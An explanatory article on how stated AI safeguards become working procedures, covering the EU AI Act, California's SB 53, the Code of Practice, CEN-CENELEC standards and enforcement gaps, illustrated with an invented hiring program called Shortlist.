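# How AI safeguards such as testing, compliance and enforcement are put into practice

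## What it takes to turn a stated safeguard into a procedure

An AI safeguard is a measure that a law, government policy or company document says will prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence. Tests before release are the best-known kind, and others include audits, accident reporting requirements and fines. A safeguard is often stated in a single sentence that leaves out most of what people need to know to carry it out.

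Take the sentence "AI systems must be tested before deployment", where deployment means release to customers or first use in real work. An engineer who receives it as an instruction cannot start, because it leaves seven blanks:

1. Who must act. The verb is passive, so the sentence names nobody. The company that builds the system could run the test, and so could the company that uses it or a government laboratory.
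2. What triggers the duty. A first sale is an obvious trigger. A trial with ten friendly customers, use by the builder's own staff, or last week's update may or may not be one.
3. What method the tester uses. One tester asks the system twenty questions; another spends two months trying to make it fail.
4. What counts as passing. Unless somebody fixes a limit in advance, any result can pass.
5. What record the tester keeps. A year later, a test that left no record looks exactly like a test that never took place.
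6. Who checks the record. It may be the tester's own manager, an auditor, a regulator or no one.
7. What follows a failure. The company may have to hold the product back, or it may only have to note the result.

### One product, two procedures

Suppose a company sells Shortlist, an invented program that scores job applications. Employers reject anyone who scores below a cut-off. Here are two ways the company could obey the sentence.

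| Blank | Loose procedure | Strict procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The sales team, which gives the demonstrations anyway | A test team with no sales targets |
| Trigger | The first sale of the first version | The first sale, and every later change to the scoring |
| Method | Staff feed in 20 applications and read the scores | Staff run 1,000 past applications from people whom recruiters judged qualified, at least 100 of them aged 55 or over |
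| Pass mark | The scores look sensible | The program wrongly rejects at most 10% of qualified applicants in each age group |
| Record | An email that reads "tested, fine" | A dated report with the data, the settings, every result and a signature |
| Check | None | An outside auditor reruns part of the test |
| Failure | Staff make a note for the next version | No sale until a repaired version passes the whole test |

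Both procedures satisfy the sentence, but they can lead to opposite decisions about the same program. Suppose Shortlist wrongly rejects 54 of 900 qualified applicants under 55, and 24 of 100 who are 55 or over. That makes 78 wrongful rejections in 1,000, or 7.8%. The strict procedure stops the sale because the rate among older applicants is 24%, above the 10% limit. Under the loose procedure, staff look at 20 applications. If those are a random draw from the same pool, the chance of finding no wrongful rejections is 0.922 to the power of 20, or about one in five. If staff find one or two, they have no limit for deciding whether that is too many.

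Adding a numerical limit to the stated safeguard would still leave choices about how to apply it. This version of Shortlist passes if a 10% limit applies to all applicants together, but fails if it applies to each age group. Had the program wrongly rejected only 8 of the 100 older applicants, the measured rate would be under the limit, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 15%. Somebody has to decide whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the top of that range. The strict procedure is not necessarily the right one, because it costs more and needs data on age that the company may not have. And if the recruiters who labelled the past applications were prejudiced, the test measures agreement with their prejudice.

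Real laws are more detailed than the invented sentence. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires testing for sensitive uses such as hiring. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the testing must happen before the system goes on the market or into use, and it must apply "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the rate of wrongful rejections, and a threshold is a limit on it. The loose procedure for Shortlist has neither, so it would not meet this requirement. But the article gives no figures and doesn't specify whether the company should set its limit for everyone together or for each age group. It also requires that the risk remaining after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who decides. A separate article places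 these duties on the company that makes the system, so that company initially judges whether its own product is acceptable.

### Providers, deployers and two uses of the word "risk"

The Act's term for the maker is "provider"; outside EU law, the maker is usually called the "developer". Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a supermarket chain that buys Shortlist to hire cashiers.

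Shortlist's provider may well not have built all of it. A product like this can run on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The model's provider, Shortlist's provider and the supermarket then each see a different part of what might go wrong. For example, the supermarket has no way to inspect the model, whose provider knows nothing about the supermarket's vacancies. Much of the detail in AI rules sets out what each of the three companies has to do.

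The Act uses the word "risk" in two senses. In one, a high-risk system is an AI system with a sensitive use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes two lists. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, and Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law, where the AI is either a safety part or the product itself. Shortlist is high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job, however simple its software is.

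Only the most capable general-purpose models pose systemic risk, which means large-scale risk from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation as examples. A crude program for sorting applications can therefore be high-risk without posing systemic risk.

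### The main laws, codes and orders

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 9, do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for areas such as hiring, the National Law Review (2026) reports. For AI in regulated products, they now apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late.

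The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary EU document that explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part that sets out duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

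The Code centres on the safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. The largest developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily before California made them compulsory in September 2025 with a law called SB 53. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue of over $500 million.

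The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

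In China, companies that offer the public generative AI services able to shape opinion or mobilise people must file them through the local internet authorities. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the process (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is much narrower. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Under New York's law, the first blank for Shortlist would name the supermarket that uses the program, whereas under the EU's testing duty it would name the company that makes it.

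### The layers through which the blanks get filled

None of these texts fills all seven blanks alone. The answers come from successive layers: the law or policy, secondary rules an agency writes under it, technical standards and codes, a company's safety framework, its internal procedure, the record, a check by an outsider, and a sanction. Lawmakers leave much to the lower layers, partly because testing methods change faster than statutes.

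A law can specify when a safeguard applies by defining a word. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, excluding access mainly for development or evaluation. This definition determines when a developer must publish the report required for each new model. A company can therefore use a model internally for months before it counts as deployed, so the law separately requires the developer's framework to cover risks from internal use.

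The next step is to write secondary rules. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 but needed such rules before it began to enforce the law. DCWP (2023) recounts a first draft in September 2022, a hearing in November, a second draft in December and another hearing in January 2023.

Standards and codes describe methods in more detail. China's national standard on generative AI, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets out basic safety requirements to support filing and testing. In Europe, a provider that signs the Code of Practice commits to fully assessing systemic risk at least before it puts a model on the market. It also commits to lighter tests along the way at "trigger points", which it may define by time, the amount of computing used in training, or who has access to the model.

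Even so, the Code largely lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The company's framework must set out risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk defined in advance, along with the precautions each tier requires and the criteria for accepting a risk. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has released a template for such a framework, based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and placeholder sections for the company to complete.

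The internal procedure beneath the framework sets out which team runs which test, how many attempts it makes, and who signs. The Code calls only for a "high-level description" of processes and measures in the framework, so its readers may never learn these details. Outsiders do see the record, though usually in shortened form. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, and to say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the full version for five years. In China, outsiders see even less, only a model name and a filing or registration number on the product.

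The last two layers, the outside check and the sanction, differ most from one instrument to another. For general-purpose models in the EU, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists powers to demand documents, evaluate a model directly and order its withdrawal, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Failing to comply with the developer's own framework is one such violation, so a developer that commits to less in its framework has fewer commitments to violate. The federal order of June 2026 sets no penalty for developers that don't participate. Its threshold for a covered model comes from a classified process, and the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August without making it public, according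 to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). As the title suggests, the think tank doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice.

A stated safeguard may also lack a way to enforce it. To find such gaps, *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking who must act on each commitment and by when, and then which later statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause will enforce it. The paper calls this the handoff. Its study of 49 documents from 19 US states, with interviews in North Carolina, found that North Carolina's framework for responsible use directs state agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect. By its own terms, however, the framework creates no enforceable right. An agency that sends no notice has neglected its duty, but the person who should have received one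 cannot use the framework to demand it.

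## Why frameworks leave the working details to others

### How often the details are missing

North Carolina's unenforceable duty to notify has many counterparts. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the widest attempt so far to measure how far governments carry out their own AI policies. Researchers in 135 countries searched for public evidence on 17 topics, including transparency, children's rights and public procurement. For each topic, they recorded whether the national government had a framework (a law, strategy or guideline) and whether it had done anything to carry it out. They found some action in 55% of the cases with an active framework. The share was 66% in the Global North (developed economies) and 45% in the Global South (developing economies).

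The 55% is a share of "cases", each of which is one topic in one country, rather than of countries or laws. Even a single training course counts as action. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had run courses or workshops to implement one. Only 28 had set up an independent oversight body, 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. (The report's closing chapter gives 29 for oversight bodies and 25 for monitoring.) The researchers also scored the frameworks on whether they name an implementing body, a plan, a budget and arrangements for monitoring.

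In other respects, the 55% may be too low. The researchers counted only public evidence dated between November 2023 and September 2025, so they missed administrative work that was not publicized. For EU countries, they accepted the AI Act and two older EU laws as binding frameworks on ten topics, but looked for implementation only at national level. They therefore did not count work by the AI Office in Brussels. Part of the gap in Europe is also due to timing, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the period ended.

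Governments can also ignore clear instructions, so a failure to act does not prove that the instructions lacked detail. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly by examining each provision in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from outside the United States and China, including the EU, Japan and Kenya. In these texts, 136 provisions call for evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. Most of the 136 name a type of test but don't specify the threshold, the benchmark or what would count as failure. Ninety provide for self-assessment, sometimes as one option among several.

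The coding covers what texts require but not what people do, a limitation that matters more in some countries than in others. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

North Carolina's AI roadmap of July 2026 gives all 25 of its recommendations an owner and a completion date. For harms such as fraud and threats to child safety, it also plans a package of bills for the 2027 legislative session. But for the state's own AI systems, Gaikwad and colleagues found that the roadmap names no instrument that would give an affected person a right. They also cite an earlier review of US federal policy, which could verify implementation by agencies for fewer than 40% of 45 AI requirements.

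The US Department of Defense has about 20 documents that bear on buying AI software, but they leave gaps. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took two invented purchases through the planning stage of the department's procedure for buying software. One was an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator, and the other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The documents were generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, they gave explicit guidance on testing but only partial guidance on data, traceability, upkeep and human oversight. For example, they don't clearly require any planning document to record where the training data came from or how accurate its labels must be, and they only partly specify what should trigger retraining. One person did all the rating, and the purchases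 were invented, so these findings are expert judgements rather than measurements, but anyone can check them against the documents.

### How well the usual explanations fit

The twenty jurisdictions set no pass mark, North Carolina lacks an enforcement instrument, and the Pentagon's guidance doesn't specify what documents should contain or what should trigger decisions. A good explanation of why drafters leave details out should account for more than one of these gaps.

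The most common defence of leaving details to developers is that they know more about their systems than regulators do. This is plainly true for the most capable models, since the company holds the training data, works with the model for months before release and employs many of the people who invent the tests. A regulator who set a testing protocol without that knowledge could easily choose the wrong one. But if lack of knowledge were the main reason, governments would be specific about the AI they run themselves, and they mostly aren't. North Carolina can list its own systems but has not named an instrument under which a benefits claimant could contest one. Adams and colleagues found that only 18% of countries have a framework requiring the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any of the 17 topics.

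Testing methods also become outdated faster than statutes. That is a reason to leave the method out of a law, but not to leave out who must act, by when, and what follows a failure. The Pentagon's guidance roughly follows this division. Its core instructions on software buying and testing date from 2020, and the detail on testing AI is in supplementary guidance from 2024, which is easier to replace. The pace of change explains less in other cases. Rules on who can enforce a duty, or what powers a testing body has, would not become outdated with a new model. Yet Schwab and colleagues found that, of the eleven jurisdictions with a body for evaluating AI, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

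Protections kept in documents that are easy to change are also easy to remove. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a 2024 US federal memorandum that required agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements.

Another reason is political. Legislators who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can all vote for the words "acceptable risk". The evidence for this is circumstantial, since few would admit to it. Drafters do seem to be more precise when an instrument isn't binding. Only five of the 20 binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues mapped define general-purpose AI or something like it, against nearly half of the non-binding ones. This may be partly because some binding laws don't need the definition. A criminal law against AI-made sexual images, for example, works without one. But Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026)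 also observe, in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than binding law. Bills with firmer duties also tend to stall. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have all drafted mandatory evaluation for providers, and none has passed it. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted said that universities, companies and civil society in Chile all opposed the government's text at the hearings.

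The best-supported explanation is that drafters lacked the power or the staff to do more. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the council that advised on North Carolina's roadmap. The state's executive can order agencies to list their AI systems and set up oversight teams, but only the legislature can create a right to sue. "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates," one member said. The same member described the people who would have to implement the plan as overwhelmed, and said that some commitments had been paced to allow for this. Two bills with enforcement provisions have been in committee since 2025. If this explanation is right, the details left unsettled should be those the drafter had no authority to settle, as is the case in North Carolina.

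Still, people explaining their own plan have some reason to blame a lack of power rather than a lack of will, and one member warned that the large model companies have "enormous influence". A lack of power can also be deliberate. The governments that founded safety institutes without enforcement powers could have sought those powers, and a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's preference for sector-by-sector rules reflects a priority on commercialising AI. In a foreword to the Global Index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, writes that frameworks in the Global South stay non-binding because governments lack bargaining power over technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace, and that legal skill has little to do with it.

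Finally, companies and products differ. A limit on wrongful rejections makes sense for a hiring program like Shortlist but not for a targeting system. "It has to be grounded in a specific use case," one North Carolina council member said of regulation. In Lugo and Davis's comparison, guidance that was adequate for one program left gaps for another. This argument for leaving out details is strong for the thousands of organisations that use AI in their work, but weaker for the most capable models, which come from so few providers that a regulator could write to each one separately.

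A framework may therefore leave out a test method or pass mark because the right one isn't known, would soon go out of date, or would differ from case to case. These reasons don't explain well why a framework names no enforcer, which has more to do with authority and political agreement.

### What precision costs

Even a drafter with full authority and plenty of staff might choose to be vague, because precision costs money. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, explained the economics in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule settles what the law requires before people act, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves part of that decision until afterwards. (Standards here are vague legal tests, not the technical standards that engineers write.) A rule costs more to write because somebody has to study the question in advance, but a standard costs more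 each time it is used, because companies pay advisers to predict what it means and a regulator or court then has to decide.

Suppose a regulator wants AI products to be adequately tested before sale. A rule with a fixed test and pass mark costs €2 million to write and €5,000 to apply to each product. The sentence "products must undergo adequate testing" costs €200,000 to write and consult on, but €50,000 to apply to each product, because the company and the regulator have to work out each time what is adequate. The fixed rule costs €1.8 million more at the start and saves €45,000 per product, so the total costs are equal at 40 products.

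| Products tested before the text goes out of date | Total cost of the precise rule | Total cost of the vague standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | €2.1 million | €1.2 million |
| 40 | €2.2 million | €2.2 million |
| 1,000 | €7 million | €50.2 million |

Whether a precise rule costs less than a vague standard depends on how many cases come up and how long the rule lasts before someone has to rewrite it. If ten developers each release two frontier models a year and a test protocol lasts one year, the protocol covers 20 models and the vague standard is cheaper. If 1,000 hiring programs like Shortlist need testing while a protocol remains valid, the precise rule costs about a seventh as much as the vague standard.

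Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A company facing a €50,000 bill for advice may guess instead. But a precise rule can be wrong for the product at hand, and for a model with dangerous abilities, one mistaken release could cost far more than any sum in the table. The totals also don't show who pays. A legislature that chooses the vague standard saves most of the drafting cost, while companies and regulators bear the extra €45,000 per product. Lawmakers may therefore favour vague standards well beyond the break-even point.

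### Letting the company write the plan

A regulator can require each company to make its own rules, an option between a detailed rule and a bare principle. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Regulators can also tell companies which equipment or technique to use, or limit the result, such as the amount of pollution leaving a chimney. Management-based regulation instead requires companies to plan. In one of the paper's examples, food safety, a processing plant must work out for itself the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each, monitor them and keep records.

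Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries where companies differ too much for one technique to work for all of them and where the regulator cannot easily measure results. Both conditions hold for the most capable AI models. Nobody can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe by waiting to see how often it happens. The safety frameworks under the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 are plans of this kind.

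The approach depends on someone competent reading the plan. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to share the result with a named authority. This matters little for the nearly half of these provisions under which the authority does the assessment itself, but when a company does it, the analysis can stay in the company's files.

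Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stricter version, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company drafts rules for its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff then monitor day-to-day conduct, and the agency checks on those staff. Once the agency has approved a company's rule, breaking it is an offence. The rules fit the company and can change when its technology does. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that approving so many rulebooks would burden the agency, and that some companies would write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law.

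SB 53 includes the last step of this procedure, letting California penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. It omits the middle step, in which an agency would approve the framework beforehand and could object that the company had set itself an easy test.

### When companies come to define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the best-known reason to distrust such arrangements. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 US organisations to trace how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but left open much of what employers had to do about it. Employers created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination policies. These spread among organisations until people generally saw them as what compliance looked like, whether or not they changed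 who got hired or promoted.

Courts then made the employers' interpretation, which had begun in personnel departments, part of the law. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined about 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges increasingly treated the existence of such offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

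AI governance also combines broad duties, an emphasis on procedure and limited enforcement, but whether it will produce the same result is an open question. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related risk, "legitimacy before protection", in which lists of government AI systems and a published roadmap may win public trust before anyone can challenge a decision. They have not shown that this has happened, and they note that organisations can adopt such structures in good faith. They name two dates in North Carolina's roadmap that will help show whether it does happen. The state plans to introduce a public feedback mechanism in December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions in March 2027. If its officials then cite these measures as protection while no office has the power to correct a decision, Edelman's account will look right. The pattern could also appear under New York City's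 hiring law, which gives employers wide discretion over whether their software is covered.

Vague duties also leave honest companies unsure what they must do, or even whether a law applies to them. Schwab and colleagues found that in 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, coverage depends only on whether a written description fits the model or its output. Only the EU and South Korea also set a numerical threshold and can designate particular models. When the promised details are late, as the EU's technical standards have been, a company must either wait or build to its best guess. Regulators also find it hard to defend a penalty if nobody could have known in advance what the duty required. Even people in the same organisation fill gaps differently. Lugo and Davis warn that Pentagon offices unaware of the supplementary guidance may test an AI system as if it were ordinary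 software.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin by binding frontier developers to high-level principles, such as a duty to make their systems safe and secure. Regulators should closely monitor how developers comply and urgently build their own expertise. As knowledge improves, many of the principles should probably be replaced with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities under a set protocol. The proposal rests on the stated assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still young, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

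This plan depends on close monitoring, because without it companies can interpret the principles to suit themselves, as those in Edelman's study did. Many governments have so far built expertise without imposing obligations. Schwab and colleagues count 23 provisions that create safety institutes, testing toolkits and similar capacity but don't require any tests. Starting with principles also doesn't guarantee that rules will follow. Developers who have grown used to a convenient reading of a principle will have reasons to defend it, so a law that starts with principles needs a fixed date for revising them.

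Precise rules work best when there are many similar cases, the result is easy to measure and the right method changes slowly. Rejection rates in hiring software and deadlines for reporting accidents come close to meeting these conditions. Principles and company-written plans are better suited to a handful of very different developers working on problems nobody fully understands, provided the regulator has the staff and access to judge what they submit. If it has neither, a crude rule may protect people better, because outsiders can see when a company has broken it.

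A single duty can combine the two approaches. A statute can specify who must test a frontier model, when they must do it, who receives the results and what happens after a failure, and leave the test method and the pass mark to a document that experts revise every year. The legislature can then write the statute without knowing how to test a model.

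## Who writes the details later: standards, codes and guidance

A statute may leave the test method and the pass mark to a later document. Under the EU AI Act, three groups write these documents. A standards committee writes technical standards for high-risk systems such as the hiring program Shortlist, thirteen independent specialists drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and Commission officials publish guidelines on how they interpret the Act. The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance from a federal agency, and South Korea relies on a government decree.

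### How a committee's text gains legal weight

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. The Commission described the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The process begins with a formal request to a recognised standards body. For AI, the European Commission chose CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. It sent the request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. That was more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so the Commission replaced the request in 2025 with one that matched the final law. CEN and CENELEC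 had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts write the drafts, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on them. Seven Commission officials attend meetings as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text.

The Commission then checks whether the finished standard covers the intended legal requirements. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, anyone who follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume they meet the corresponding part of the law unless somebody shows otherwise. The European Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

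Harmonised standards are voluntary. Shortlist's provider could devise its own testing method, but it would have to persuade the authorities that the method was good enough. If it followed a harmonised standard on testing instead, an authority that disagreed would have to argue that the method was inadequate. This advantage is why companies care so much about the standards. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act.

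EN 18286 was the first AI standard to complete the whole route. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its own work. JTC 21's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), went to the national bodies for comment in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost 41 months after the original request. As CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) points out, the standard isn't specific to any sector, so Shortlist's provider is unlikely to find a limit on wrongful rejections in it. Other standards in the series are meant to cover topics such as data and accuracy.

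### How late standards helped to delay the law

By autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC knew that the standards would not be ready by August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to start. In October they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. Even if they met that target, the rules would have started to apply before the standards explaining how to follow them were available.

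The law firm CMS reports that several committee members also opposed the plan, warning that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Standards bodies are slow partly because they look for a text that most participants can accept, and a small drafting group saves time by leaving some participants out.

The Commission pressed JTC 21 to deliver the "long-overdue" standards at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. On 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that tied the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The rules for areas such as hiring would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and those for AI in regulated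 products after twelve months. Without that confirmation, the rules would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 dropped the confirmation requirement and kept the two dates.

Late standards were only one reason for the delay. The Commission also presented the package as a way to reduce administrative burdens on businesses, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Act's duties never legally depended on standards, and if requested standards are late, the Act lets the Commission write its own substitutes, called common specifications. EU lawmakers moved the date instead. This gives companies time to read the standards before they have to comply, but people rejected by a hiring program will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

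### When engineers decide questions of rights

The committee can settle policy questions as well as technical ones. A standard on bias, for example, might specify whether a limit on Shortlist's wrongful rejections applies to all applicants together or to each age group separately. That statistical choice determines how much protection older applicants get.

Soon after the Commission proposed the Act, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a similar argument in a complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies" and asked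 the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working papers to the public.

The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the people who write such standards should work as openly as other lawmakers. That goes further than the 2024 ruling, which concerned finished standards rather than drafts and minutes.

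In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely and is responsible for the final check. It had held a trial review of all the draft standards in February 2025, with about a dozen officials, and concluded that it had the expertise to judge them. But it described standard-setting as private, market-driven and based on consensus, and maintained that it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Groups that represent the public do take part; for example, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

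This answers the worry that no public body has the last word, but it is less convincing on the influence of whoever writes the draft. The Commission can reject a standard that conflicts with the Act, but a requirement that risk be "acceptable" allows many different limits, so the final check leaves most of the committee's choices in place. Commission officials also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for. Without that information, neither officials nor the public can easily tell whether one industry has shaped a draft.

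The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, her office announced that she had asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

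### How the Code of Practice took shape

The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to take responsibility for drafting the Code of Practice, and their names were public. They had to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical precautions, and company governance. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the paper that recommended starting with principles and moving to rules.

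An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The drafters received another 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They also held workshops with providers and met representatives of member states and the European Parliament. The Act called for a final text by 2 May 2025, but it came out in July, nine months after the chairs' appointment.

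The Code became less specific during drafting. The second draft included performance indicators, such as giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The third draft dropped all the indicators and relied on stronger reporting duties instead.

Testing by outsiders before release was one of the most contested provisions. Under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider needed outside assessors if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

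The drafters published their reasons. Some respondents wanted stricter requirements than the first draft contained, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers pointed out that there were few qualified assessors and feared that the measure would amount to requiring approval before release. The drafters responded that a provider could disagree with its assessors, and that the results had to reach the AI Office only when the model went on the market.

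The third draft made outside assessment the default for every model with systemic risk unless it was "sufficiently safe". The final Code kept that default, with exceptions for models that are at least as safe as a suitable reference model and for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. A provider that uses no outside evaluator has to justify this in its model report, where it tells the AI Office how it assessed the risks and why it went ahead with the model.

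Companies also disputed access after release and how often they would have to report. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, puts the providers' case. It objects to giving outsiders "non-restrictive" access to models, on the grounds that companies normally admit selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality conditions. It also asks the drafters to delete the requirement that companies report every six months on whether their safety frameworks are adequate and being followed. It argues that these reports would divert safety staff into redundant paperwork, and that companies should instead report when a model's risks change substantially.

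The final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, gave each side something:

| Issue | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' access after release | "Non-restrictive" access, under security rules | "Adequate" free access for evaluators chosen under criteria the company publishes |
| Wait before outsiders may publish | 60 days | At most 30 business days (about six weeks), except in unusual cases |
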